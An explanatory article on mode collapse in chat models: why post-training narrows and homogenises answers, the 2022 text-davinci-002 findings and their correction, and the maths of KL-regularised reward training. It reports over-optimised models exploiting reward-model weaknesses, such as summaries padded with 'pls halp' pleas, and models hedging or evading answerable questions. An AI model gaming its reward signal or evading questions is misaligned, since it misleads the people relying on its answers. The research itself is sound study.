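# Mode collapse and the Assistant persona: why chat models give narrow, hedged answers and which character they are simulating

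## How a chat model is made and what mode collapse means

A chat model is a language model that a developer has trained to answer people in conversation. It starts as a base model, a network trained only to predict the next piece of text. The later training that turns it into a chat model is called post-training. Post-training makes models far more useful, but it also makes their answers less varied than those of the base models they came from. Another side effect is that chat models often hedge, which means not committing to an answer even when the question supports one, or evade, which means avoiding a question without saying why.

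The loss of variety shows when someone repeats a request. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked several versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 for a four-line poem about coffee and printed five poems from each. In one chat model's poems, the phrase "Lifting fog" appears in all five. Three open with "Rich aroma fills the air" and the other two with "Steaming cup, aromatic delight". The base model's five poems share no lines. One is about adenosine and synapses, another mentions a drop of poison and unrequited love, and a third is a few unrhymed words beginning "Mighty caffeine".

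### Prediction, sampling and temperature

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, as Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, sets out, the developer adjusts the network to minimise the negative log-likelihood of real text:

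−[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})]

Here x₁ to x_T are the tokens of a text in order. The sum shrinks as the network gives more probability to the tokens people wrote.

This objective does not require the model to answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the largest Llama 3.1 base model the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the 2009 calendar. Researchers therefore usually give a base model a text whose natural continuation is the answer, rather than a bare question. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) uses prompts of this kind, such as "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". This complicates comparisons between a base model and its chat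 version, since the two usually receive different prompts.

To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This process, called sampling, is why the same request can produce different answers. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities before each draw. The program raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.41, 0.29 and 0.29. At temperatures close to zero, the program picks the most probable token almost every time. Many experiments also use a setting called top-p, which excludes the least likely tokens.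 With top-p at 0.9, the program draws only from the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9.

### The stages of post-training

Training recipes differ, and few developers publish theirs in full. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. For *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), it released the training data and intermediate models from every stage, which makes this model family good for experiments on the stage at which variety is lost. For the larger of the two model sizes, training the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about nine.

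Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The developer collects requests with good answers and trains the network to imitate the answers, still by predicting the next token. The network learns to respond to a request instead of continuing its text, and it picks up the length, layout and tone of a good answer. People can write these examples, but other models now write many of them. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) puts the SFT data for Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, at about 2.3 million examples, with just two other models as the teachers.

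The next stage requires a reward model, a separate network that scores how much people would like an answer. Raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and the network learns scores that fit their picks. It usually does this using the Bradley-Terry model, in which a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is an answer's score. A therefore has a 50% chance of being picked when the scores are equal and about an 88% chance when its score is two points higher. Because the scores are fitted to the raters' picks, they reflect whatever influences those picks, including the raters' tastes.

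Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model to train the chat model. The chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts probability towards answers that scored well. A KL penalty discourages the model's probabilities from moving far from those it started with. Training thus maximises the average score minus β times the distance moved, where the developer chooses β. This trade-off has an exact solution, which one of the explanations below uses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same aim without a separate reward model. It uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the baseline.

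Many recent recipes end with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers. The program compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and the result is the reward. Raters' preferences don't affect the reward at this stage, but no such program exists for tasks like writing a poem about coffee. Ettinger and colleagues also trained a set of models with RLVR directly from the base model, without SFT or preference data, which lets researchers see what the omitted stages do.

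Base training and post-training overlap. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed instructions and reasoning traces into a late part of base training to prepare the model for post-training. Recent base models have also been trained on a good deal of text written by chat models. The web page *Generative AI mode collapse* says people use ChatGPT so widely to write and rewrite text that even models without RLHF end up imitating it.

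### Mode collapse, low temperature and model collapse

In statistics, the mode of a distribution is its most probable value. Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate strongly on a few answers even though many would do. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) define it in nearly the same way, as favouring a narrow set of responses over the wider range of plausible ones. The pseudonymous writer Janus applied the term to language models in 2022, using examples that later needed some correction.

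A model has collapsed only if it gives a narrow range of answers when many would do, so one that always names Paris as the capital of France has not collapsed. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chat model that answers a request for a joke about coffee five times with the same pun, about a coffee that got mugged. It also matters what kind of variety is lost. A base model that gives nine different results for one sum is more varied than a chat model that gets it right each time, but the extra results are wrong. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore measure the variety among correct answers separately from the variety among all answers.

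A low temperature also makes answers repeat, but temperature is applied when a token is drawn and doesn't change the network. Mode collapse is in the probabilities the network itself produces, so it shows at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature is a poor cure. Suppose a request has four good answers of one token each, and the model gives one of them a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Considering only those four, a temperature of 2 lowers the first to about 0.77 and raises the others to about 0.08 each. That is still lopsided, and every token that fits none of the four answers has gained as well. West and Potts met this problem when they asked models for a random whole number from 0 to 10. They raised the temperature of the smaller chat models until the next-token probabilities were spread at least as widely as the base model's. The numbers were still less evenly distributed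 than the base model's, and West and Potts concluded that much of the extra spread had gone to tokens outside the valid range. *Generative AI mode collapse* calls the temperature setting useless in such models, but the arithmetic above shows that this is an overstatement.

Mode collapse is different from "model collapse", the decay that occurs when developers train models on text from earlier models, then train further models on the output of those. As Fortier and colleagues summarise the research, each round loses more of the tails, or rare cases, of the original distribution. Mode collapse doesn't require a succession of models and can be seen by comparing a single chat model with its base model. The two problems can still reinforce each other, because a chat model that writes SFT examples for another model can pass on its narrowness.

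### Measuring variety

The most basic measure of variety is entropy, which builds on the idea of surprise. An answer with probability p carries a surprise of −log₂ p bits, so an answer with probability 0.25 carries 2 bits, one with probability 0.01 about 6.6 bits, and one with probability 0.97 only 0.04 bits. Entropy is the average surprise, with each answer weighted by how often it occurs:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

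If a model assigns a probability of 0.25 to each of four answers, the entropy is 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits. If it assigns 0.97 to one and 0.01 to each of the other three, the entropy is 0.97 × 0.044 + 3 × 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.24 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of answers, which is exactly 4 in the even case and about 1.2 in the lopsided one, where the model nearly always gives the same answer even though all four are possible.

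Nobody can list every possible poem about coffee with its probability, so researchers work from samples. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) describes the usual set-up, which measures diversity across a group of outputs that the model generated independently from the same prompt. Two poems from such a group will rarely match word for word, so the measure must also account for how similar they are.

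One way to measure variety is to compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate network computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two lists is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated, and subtracting it from 1 gives a distance. Karouzos and colleagues draw 16 outputs per prompt and average this distance over all 120 pairs, so 0 means complete collapse. Fortier and colleagues instead report the average similarity over 50 outputs per prompt, so a high figure means little variety. The two groups also use different embedding networks, so subtracting one group's figure from 1 does not make it comparable with the other's.

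The Vendi score uses the same similarities to estimate an effective number of different answers. It starts from a table of the similarities between every pair of outputs, with each entry divided by the number of outputs, K. The table's eigenvalues add up to 1 and behave like the shares of the separate themes in the sample. The score is the effective number, in the sense above, calculated from the entropy of these shares. It equals 1 when all the outputs are identical and K when they are wholly unrelated. Four poems that form two pairs of duplicates, with nothing in common between the pairs, score 2. Two poems with a similarity of 0.5 score about 1.75.

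All these measures have blind spots. Counting shared words or phrases would catch "Lifting fog" but would miss five paraphrases of one idea. Embeddings catch the paraphrases, but Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) point out in *I've Seen How This Goes* that they can miss patterns unlike those in their training data. They instead feed the answers to a base model one after another and record how surprising the last one still is. A variety score means little without some measure of quality, since random gibberish would also score high, so they multiply the result by a term for how plausible each answer is by itself.

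### The character in the conversation

Entropy and similar measures capture how narrow the answers are, but not that they sound as if they came from one speaker. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) traces this to the training of the base model. Much of the text the model learns to predict is by or about people, and predicting it well requires some model of them. In the paper's example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a base model must keep track of what each of them knows and wants. A persona is a character that a language model can simulate in this way, with traits, beliefs and a manner of speaking.

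A conversation with a chat model is laid out like a script, with turns for the user and turns for a speaker usually named the Assistant. The model writes the Assistant's turns by predicting what comes next. Even a base model can do this crudely. Marks and colleagues mention a 2021 experiment in which the prompt opened with fourteen sample conversations featuring a helpful Assistant, and the model continued in the same way. Post-training then adjusts the network so that it writes these turns as the developer wants. A chat model voices a character when the text in these turns reads as the speech of someone with fairly stable traits, and the Assistant is that character. The chat model itself is the network that computes the probabilities, and it can also write a villain's lines if a user asks for them.

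Researchers disagree about how far the Assistant's traits explain what a chat model writes. But a speaker with settled tastes tends to give similar answers to similar requests, so these traits may affect the variety of the model's answers as well as their tone. There are three main explanations for the narrow, hedged answers, and they can all be partly true. One is that reward training concentrates probability on the few answers that score best. Another is that the model learned hedging and evasion as habits, from raters' judgements and from its training text. The third is that the model has inferred from its training that the Assistant is a bland and cautious character, and writes what such a character would say.

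## What was seen in 2022, and what had to be corrected

Janus brought the term "mode collapse" to language models in *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong about text-davinci-002. OpenAI offered this model to developers before it launched ChatGPT. The model had no separate turns for a user and an Assistant. It continued whatever text it received, as a base model does, but OpenAI had post-trained it to follow instructions. Janus compared it with davinci, the original GPT-3 base model. OpenAI's website could colour each token by its probability, which made narrow answers easy to see.

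### Bugs and greentexts

Janus asked text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?" several times at a temperature of 1. The replies were nearly identical, and all stated that there is no one answer to this question. Most tokens had very high probabilities, often above 99%. The base model's replies varied far more. When Janus asked "Are AIs real?", text-davinci-002 gave almost the same text as it had about bugs.

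Janus first suspected that the model had picked up a habit from its training examples. Some of these probably showed it how to answer controversial questions without alienating anybody, and questions like "Are bugs real?" look a little like those. The stock reply would suit "Are ghosts real?" well. This explanation is close to the view that models learned to hedge from raters and training text.

Janus came to doubt that this was enough after trying to generate greentexts, short first-person stories in clipped lines, a form from the message board 4chan. The stories were meant to be about a lawyer whom LaMDA, a Google chatbot, had hired through the engineer Blake Lemoine, but the lawyer kept leaving just as the story was getting started. When Janus restarted from a slightly later line, the lawyer still left, and the stories differed mainly in whether the Google employee was "disappointed" or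 "relieved" (once, "crestfallen"). OpenAI's training examples probably didn't include many greentexts about chatbots hiring lawyers, let alone ones in which the lawyer leaves so early. Janus concluded that the narrowing had spread to kinds of text that post-training didn't cover.

### Random numbers

Asking for a random number is a cleaner test than asking for a story, because nobody disputes what the right distribution is. The answer is also a single token, so the experimenter can read the model's probabilities directly instead of drawing hundreds of samples.

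Janus's main prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100 and ended with the words "Ok, the integer is". A fair generator would give each number a probability of about 1%. The base model came fairly close, with a slight lean towards 42, but text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. When Janus varied the prompt, small changes in wording usually didn't change the most likely number, but a completely different prompt often did. That number was usually 97, 33 or 42, and its probability ranged from about 10% to about 70%.

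People are bad at inventing random numbers, so a model that predicts what a person would say should be biased too, which could explain some of these results. To rule this out, Janus wrote prompts in which the speaker only reports the result of a fair die. text-davinci-002's answers were still biased, this time towards the highest number.

Janus did get a fairly flat distribution from one prompt, which laid the text out as a session with a Python interpreter. With that prompt, text-davinci-002 spread its probabilities more evenly than davinci did. The same code worked much less well inside a chat. The model could therefore still produce a nearly even spread, but whether it did depended on the kind of document it was continuing.

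### Temperature and attractors

Janus used the question about bugs to test whether a higher temperature would undo the effect of post-training, as it should if post-training had simply acted like a lower temperature. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9 the replies soon became incoherent, but until the first absurd token they still stayed close to the claim that there is no universal answer.

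An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.99, ten sensible alternatives have 0.001 each, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens have one in ten billion each. At a temperature of 1.4, the top token still has about 93%, and the nonsensical tokens together have about 0.3%. At 1.9, the top token falls to 65% and the sensible alternatives together reach 17%, but the nonsensical tokens reach 18%.

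Temperature also leaves the order of the tokens unchanged, so no setting can turn a distribution that peaks at 42 into one that peaks at 97. Janus found no general correlation between how davinci and text-davinci-002 ranked the numbers. OpenAI probably did not make text-davinci-002 from davinci, which weakens the comparison, but code-davinci-002, the more likely base model, ranked the numbers much as davinci did.

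The behaviour of the text over many steps persuaded Janus most. These experiments used a temperature of zero, so the model always chose its most probable token. Janus took a finished answer about bugs, changed a few words in the middle and let the model continue from there. When Janus changed "since there" to "since bugs", the model adjusted the grammar and then ended the answer almost as before, leaving the matter up to each individual. Janus then inserted a much stranger sentence, about people who "naively believe mere shadows to be substance". The final sentence was word for word the same as in the original answer.

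Janus called such endings attractors, a term from the mathematics of dynamical systems. An attractor is an ending or template that a model's text returns to even after someone has altered the text midway. After several more edits, one version did escape and concluded that bugs are probably real, and the tokens on this new path also had high probabilities. Janus had found nothing similar in the base model, even at low temperatures. A handful of edits to the answer to one question, with no count of how often the text came back, is good evidence that attractors exist but poor evidence of how common they are.

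Not every prompt caused collapse. Questions and instructions were the most likely to, which fits the idea that the effect is strongest on text that resembles the training examples. Text that invited repetition also tended to cause it. Examples in the prompt could prevent it. Riley Goodside, who was well known for experiments with prompts, had asked GPT-3 to describe the shapes of letters and got back shuffled combinations of rectangles and lines. Janus suspected that the model was again text-davinci-002, and got fairly accurate descriptions from that model by first showing it letters described in several different ways.

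### Two over-optimised models

Janus added two cases from other people's work in which the training method was not in doubt. In both, a model had been trained for too long or too hard against a reward model.

The better documented case comes from OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and an appendix shows the output of one they had deliberately over-optimised. It summarises a tenant's complaint about a broken fridge as "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer", followed by three question marks, the words "negatively effecting", some remarks on finances and relationships "thoght wise", and a plea that ends in "pls halp". The summaries of a post about taking up gymnastics and another about a roommate secretly charging a guest rent follow much the same template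 and repeat the misspellings. The researchers note that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post, so the subject varies while nearly everything else stays fixed.

One test in the same paper hints at where the pleas for help came from. The researchers gave their reward models pairs of summaries in which one was clearly better. For this test, they took good summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people aren't asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The smaller reward model preferred the original summary only 34% of the time. The over-optimised model had trained against a reward model of that size. If that reward model had the same weakness, adding the plea would have raised the score of most summaries.

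The other case is an anecdote from Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI. He told Janus about a GPT model that the company had accidentally over-optimised for positive sentiment. Whatever story the model was given, its continuation ended up at a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding. The anecdote is a vivid illustration but weak evidence, because the prompts all came from a collection of fiction and Janus retold it from memory, with no outputs to show.

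If the anecdote is accurate, this attractor was also wider than those in text-davinci-002, where different prompts led to different stock endings. Janus guessed that a model first acquires many separate attractors, which merge into one as optimisation continues, but the post includes no experiment that tests this.

### The correction

Janus originally titled the post "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF" but soon had to drop the last three words. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (19 November 2022), Janus reported learning from several credible sources that OpenAI had probably not used RLHF on text-davinci-002.

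The method OpenAI did use, which it called FeedME, is a form of supervised fine-tuning. The model learned to imitate answers written by people, along with earlier models' outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. No reward model scored the new model's own attempts during training.

The mistake was common. OpenAI had announced that its instruction-following models were trained with RLHF, and only a side note mentioned that the available versions used a "similar but slightly different" method. In a 2025 forum thread titled *openai lied about sft vs rlhf*, one participant called this a lie. Another thought a very careful reader could have worked out the truth, and a third asked whether anyone had. Janus had talked to dozens of people for months about the model's oddities "due to RLHF", and no one had objected.

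It had also been reasonable to suspect RLHF, because a base model does best in training when its probabilities are as spread out as the data justify, and reinforcement learning contains no such incentive. Even after the correction, RLHF may still have contributed indirectly. A commenter under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* had asked Jan Leike of OpenAI which models wrote the top-rated samples. Leike answered that they came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few samples from base models, if any. If some of those earlier models had already collapsed after RLHF, text-davinci-002 might have copied their narrowness.

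Keeping only the top-rated samples also narrows the output. Suppose half of a model's outputs follow a template, and raters give full marks to 30% of these and 10% of the rest. Three quarters of the samples kept will follow the template, and a model that imitates them faithfully will use it three quarters of the time. The correction rules out the simple explanation that reinforcement learning, applied directly to text-davinci-002, produced everything Janus saw.

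### The test on text-davinci-003

OpenAI's next model in the series, text-davinci-003, made a better test possible because it was trained with real RLHF, as the data company Scale explained in *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* Researchers at Conjecture, the AI company where Janus had done the original work, tried Janus's prompts on it and stated the result in their title, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (March 2023).

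The preference for 97 was gone. The researchers computed the entropy of the next token for four prompts that asked for a random number, two from Janus and two new. The base model did not consistently have the highest entropy, and on a further prompt it had the lowest. They also gave davinci the start of the greentext at a temperature of 0.3. Somebody left in six of the first ten continuations, and three others got stuck repeating the same few lines. The abrupt exit that had puzzled Janus was therefore not peculiar to the tuned model.

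The test has several weaknesses, some of which the researchers pointed out themselves. It used only four or five prompts. The two new ones imitated a Python session and a command line, and Janus had already found that text-davinci-002 behaved well on that sort of text. OpenAI's interface revealed only the most probable tokens, so the researchers could only give ranges for the entropies. A temperature of 0.3 makes any model repeat itself, which limits what the greentexts can show. The researchers also started with davinci as the base model, until commenters told them that both tuned models descended from code-davinci-002. Most of their observations stood after they added code-davinci-002, but some of the most striking examples of a collapsed base model had come from davinci.

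The researchers offered a reason why RLHF might do less damage than fine-tuning. The KL penalty in RLHF keeps the trained model close to its starting point, and two distributions that are close enough must have similar entropies. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. The argument is mathematically correct, but the researchers warned that the bound might be too loose to matter, and figures from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* suggest that it is. Moving from 100 equally likely answers to a single one requires a KL distance of log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. The larger of the final summarising models, which was not over-optimised, had moved about 20 bits from its starting point, enough to pick out one summary from more than a million equally likely ones. A KL penalty of ordinary strength therefore leaves plenty of room for collapse.

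### Entropy per token and the GPT-4 calibration plot

The most useful objection came from the writer Gwern, in the comments under *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. Gwern argued that entropy per token can stay high even when every text ends in the same place. A chess grandmaster facing a weak opponent may have many equally good moves at every turn that all lead to a win. Similarly, the wedding-party model could have had many plausible next words at each step while its texts still all ended at a wedding party.

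The kind of ending can account for very little of a story's entropy. The entropy of a whole story equals the entropy of its kind of ending plus the entropy of the story once that ending is settled. Suppose stories are 200 tokens long and average 2 bits per token, or 400 bits in all. If there are eight equally likely kinds of ending, the choice among them contributes 3 bits. A model that always chose the wedding but otherwise varied as much as before would lose less than 1% of its entropy. Readers would notice the change, but it would barely show on a graph of entropy per token.

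Gwern's impression was the reverse of the Conjecture result. text-davinci-003 wrote poems like greeting cards and was hard to steer, text-davinci-002 switched topics and forms easily, and davinci was the most varied. This was one person's experience, based partly on a few hours with Japanese verse one night, though Gwern said that others who generated more than a few poems noticed the same thing. Gwern suggested comparing the embeddings of whole texts. A Conjecture researcher replied that they had tried this with OpenAI's embeddings and given up because similar texts came out far apart.

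On a wider range of tasks, entropy per token does fall after post-training. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) convert average entropy per token into an effective number of next tokens, which they call the branching factor. They tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on tasks that included news writing, stories and exam questions. The post-trained versions had a branching factor two to five times lower than the base models, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2. With so few likely next tokens, settings such as top-p have few left to exclude, which helps explain why they affect chat models so weakly. Gwern's point still applies, since the branching factor is also an average over tokens and would miss a model whose stories reached the same wedding in many different ways.

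OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) had already provided other evidence by the time the Conjecture post appeared. It includes two plots of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a well-calibrated model is correct on about 70% of the questions where it gives its answer a probability of 70%. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, and used the probabilities of the letters A to D as its confidence. Confidence and accuracy matched closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards.

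This affects variety because a calibrated model that splits its probability between two answers will give each of them some of the time. If post-training raises the leading answer from 60% to 95% without making it any more likely to be right, the model will give that answer almost every time it is asked. The Conjecture researchers accepted that the plot showed an RLHF model with lower entropy, and they narrowed their claim. They now said that the effect was less clear-cut than people on the forum believed, and that they knew of no strong argument that RLHF causes more collapse than fine-tuning does.

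OpenAI's plots cover one model and one kind of test, and they don't show which stage of post-training harmed calibration because they only compare the model before and after the whole process. Later work has found the same loss in other models. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) puts the average gap between confidence and accuracy at about 21% for GPT-4o. For a Llama 3.1 model trained with SFT and DPO, the gap was about 25% on medical exam questions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of one Mistral model and finds that the DPO version is badly calibrated and the base and SFT-only versions are better. The suggested reason is that base training and SFT both reward a model for giving accurate probabilities, and DPO doesn't.

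### The number test with known models

The strongest support for Janus's observation, rather than the diagnosis, is West and Potts's random-number test on models whose training is public. They collected 1,500 whole numbers from 0 to 10 from the Llama 3.1 base model and 1,500 from each of four post-trained versions. All the post-trained versions favoured 7, and Meta's chat version gave it most of the time. Their distributions were roughly ten or more times further from an even spread than the base model's. The base model also gave 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have amplified an existing bias in this family. Janus's two models had mostly favoured different numbers from each other.

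Asking for ten numbers at once made the totals much more even, and with the larger models some post-trained versions gave more even totals than the base model. But the post-trained versions' sequences weren't random, because they had too few repeats. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers usually contain about three repeats, and the base model's sequences most often had three. Every post-trained version most often produced no repeats, which a fair generator would do only about once in 650 attempts. People also avoid repeats when they try to look random.

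The version trained with SFT alone had the least skewed single numbers of the four, but was still clearly worse than the base model. So this kind of narrowing can happen without reward training on the model itself, as the correction about text-davinci-002 had implied. But the doubt that Leike's answer raised about that model remains.

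## The view that reward training itself narrows the output

The correction about text-davinci-002 showed that a model can collapse without RLHF being applied to it directly, but there are still mathematical reasons to think that RLHF narrows a model's output. The quantity that RLHF maximises has a known best solution, which at common settings gives nearly all the probability to the top-scoring answers, even if others score almost as well.

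### The objective and its optimum

RLHF looks for the model π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a request, y is a complete answer, and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that answer to that request. The reward r(x, y) is usually the reward model's score, and E is the average over answers drawn from π. The reference model, π_ref, stays fixed during training. It is often the model after SFT, but the theoretical papers usually treat it as the base model. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over answers drawn from π, with natural logarithms. β sets the weight of the KL penalty.

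Suppose first that β is zero, so that only the reward counts. The best model then always gives the highest-scoring answer, because putting probability on any other answer lowers the average reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a perfect reward model would not help. Even if one answer really were the best, nobody would want a model that could write nothing else. When several answers tie for the highest score, every way of dividing the probability among them earns the same reward, so giving it all to one of them is optimal, as Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Diverse Preference Optimization*.

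When β is above zero, there is exactly one best solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each answer's original probability is multiplied by exp(r/β), the number e raised to the power r/β. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, solve the formula for r and put the result into the objective. The objective becomes

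J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every π. The KL distance in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. Maximising the objective therefore means bringing the model as close as possible to π*, which is also the target of DPO.

Lambert's *Lecture 10* gives 0.05 as the current value of β in open-instruct, an open-source training program. At that value, if two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.2, the better answer becomes exp(0.2/0.05) = e⁴, or about 55 times, as likely as the other. Their probabilities end at about 98% and 2%.

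Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.2 means raters would pick the better answer only 55% of the time. Training makes the model give that answer almost every time, and it amplifies small errors in the reward model's scores in the same way. With β at 1, the optimum would have matched the raters' 55 to 45 split.

### Targets with one peak

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask what a model would look like if training reached this optimum perfectly. They compare two answers to the same request, which makes Z cancel:

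log [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = log [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

If both answers are equally likely under the reference model, only the last term matters. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a common value for β. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

If the rewards are equal, the last term disappears and the original ratio stays the same, whatever β is. This is the usual situation in RLVR, where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer 0. If the reference model gives one correct answer 15 times as often as another, the optimal policy does too. Lowering β makes wrong answers rarer but doesn't change the ratio between the two correct ones.

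When both the rewards and the original probabilities differ, β determines which answer is more likely. In one example, a common answer has a reward of 0.75, and another, nearly seven times rarer, has a reward of 1. The two are equally likely when β is about 0.13. A higher β favours the common answer, and a lower one favours the rarer answer. At 0.05, the rarer answer has about 96% of their combined probability.

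Some researchers hope to avoid this by changing the direction of the KL penalty. KL distance is not symmetric. The usual penalty, known as reverse KL, averages over the trained model's answers, and forward KL averages over the reference model's answers instead. Textbooks often describe reverse KL as settling on one peak of a distribution and forward KL as covering all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this holds for a rigid model, such as a single bell curve fitted to two humps. A flexible enough model can match both humps in either direction. What matters more is the target, and a forward penalty has a different one:

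π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Λ is the constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the two answers with scores 0.2 apart and β at 0.05, this formula gives about 89% and 11%, which is less lopsided than 98% and 2%. But with β at 0.001, the higher-scoring answer gets 99.7%. If two answers have equal rewards, the ratio between them again stays at its original value.

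The word "designed" in the paper's title fits unequal rewards better than equal ones. GX-Chen and colleagues count a target as having several peaks only if every high-reward answer has a high probability, so a target that keeps a ratio of 15 to 1 doesn't qualify. But when rewards are equal, the objective only preserves an imbalance that the reference model already had.

Their remedy changes the rewards. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer, then picks as an anchor the good answer z that the reference model finds most likely. Every good answer y receives this reward in place of its own:

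r(z) + β [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

The extra reward exactly offsets the reference model's preference for the anchor, so all good answers are equally likely in the optimum. This extra reward can be small. With β at 0.05, a correct answer 15 times rarer than the anchor needs a bonus of only about 0.14. However, training then no longer favors an excellent answer over one that just passes the threshold.

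GX-Chen and colleagues tried this on a small chat model, which they trained on real users' requests using a reward model's scores. They then drew ten answers to each test prompt and estimated how many were distinct. The estimate was 4.0 before training and 3.9 to 4.0 after ordinary reinforcement learning, well within the margin of error. With the changed rewards it was 4.1 or 4.6, depending on the direction of the penalty. Average embedding distance fell from 0.22 to about 0.19 in every trained version, including those with the changed rewards. On open-ended requests, then, ordinary training reduced diversity modestly, and the changed rewards restored only some of it.

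In a simpler test, they asked a language model to pick 1 or 2 at random and rewarded either number equally, as long as the format was right. All but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number. With the changed rewards, many runs produced both about equally often. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the model had favoured from the start, but some settled on 2. When rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the model's original ratio of 1s to 2s, so the runs that settled on 2 cannot have been at the optimum, and something in the training process must have pushed them to 2.

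### How the leading answer gains more

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a process. They look at outcomes, meaning what an answer amounts to, such as the final number in a solution. They leave out the KL penalty and assume that training follows the slope of the average reward exactly, without sampling noise. The ratio between the probabilities of outcomes i and j then changes at the rate

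d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Here p_i is the current probability of outcome i, and a_i is its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average reward. The probability appears on the right because the algorithm learns from answers the model produces, so more common outcomes get more of the updates. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more common one gains more probability, which increases its share of the next updates.

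Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 20%, and a wrong answer 50%. Under the equation, when the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the correct ones are at about 82% and 17%. When it has fallen to 0.1%, they are at about 93% and 7%. The optimum with a KL penalty would have kept the correct answers at their original ratio of three to two.

Sinha and colleagues describe the ratio's growth as exponential. When rewards are equal, the ratio grows more slowly, because the advantage of the correct answers shrinks as the wrong answer disappears. The more common answer still takes over eventually, as they claim, but a developer who stops training early would keep some of the variety.

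Sinha and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a program that moves through a grid to one of two endpoints with equal rewards. Thirty-five paths lead to the first endpoint and seven to the second. The program found both early in training but soon went to the first nearly every time, even with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the probabilities spread out. When they divided each reward by how often its outcome had come up in the current batch, the program kept visiting both.

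They also trained a 4-billion-parameter chat model on three kinds of puzzle with many correct answers, this time with a KL penalty. In one kind, the model had to propose three-dimensional structures that would look right from above. After ordinary training, the model's samples covered 32% of the correct structures, and dividing the rewards raised this to 90%. On the other two kinds, coverage rose from 16% to 44% and from about 10% to 61%. These gains support the proposed mechanism. But the method depends on counting how often each outcome occurs, which is easy for puzzles and hard for poems, since every poem may be different.

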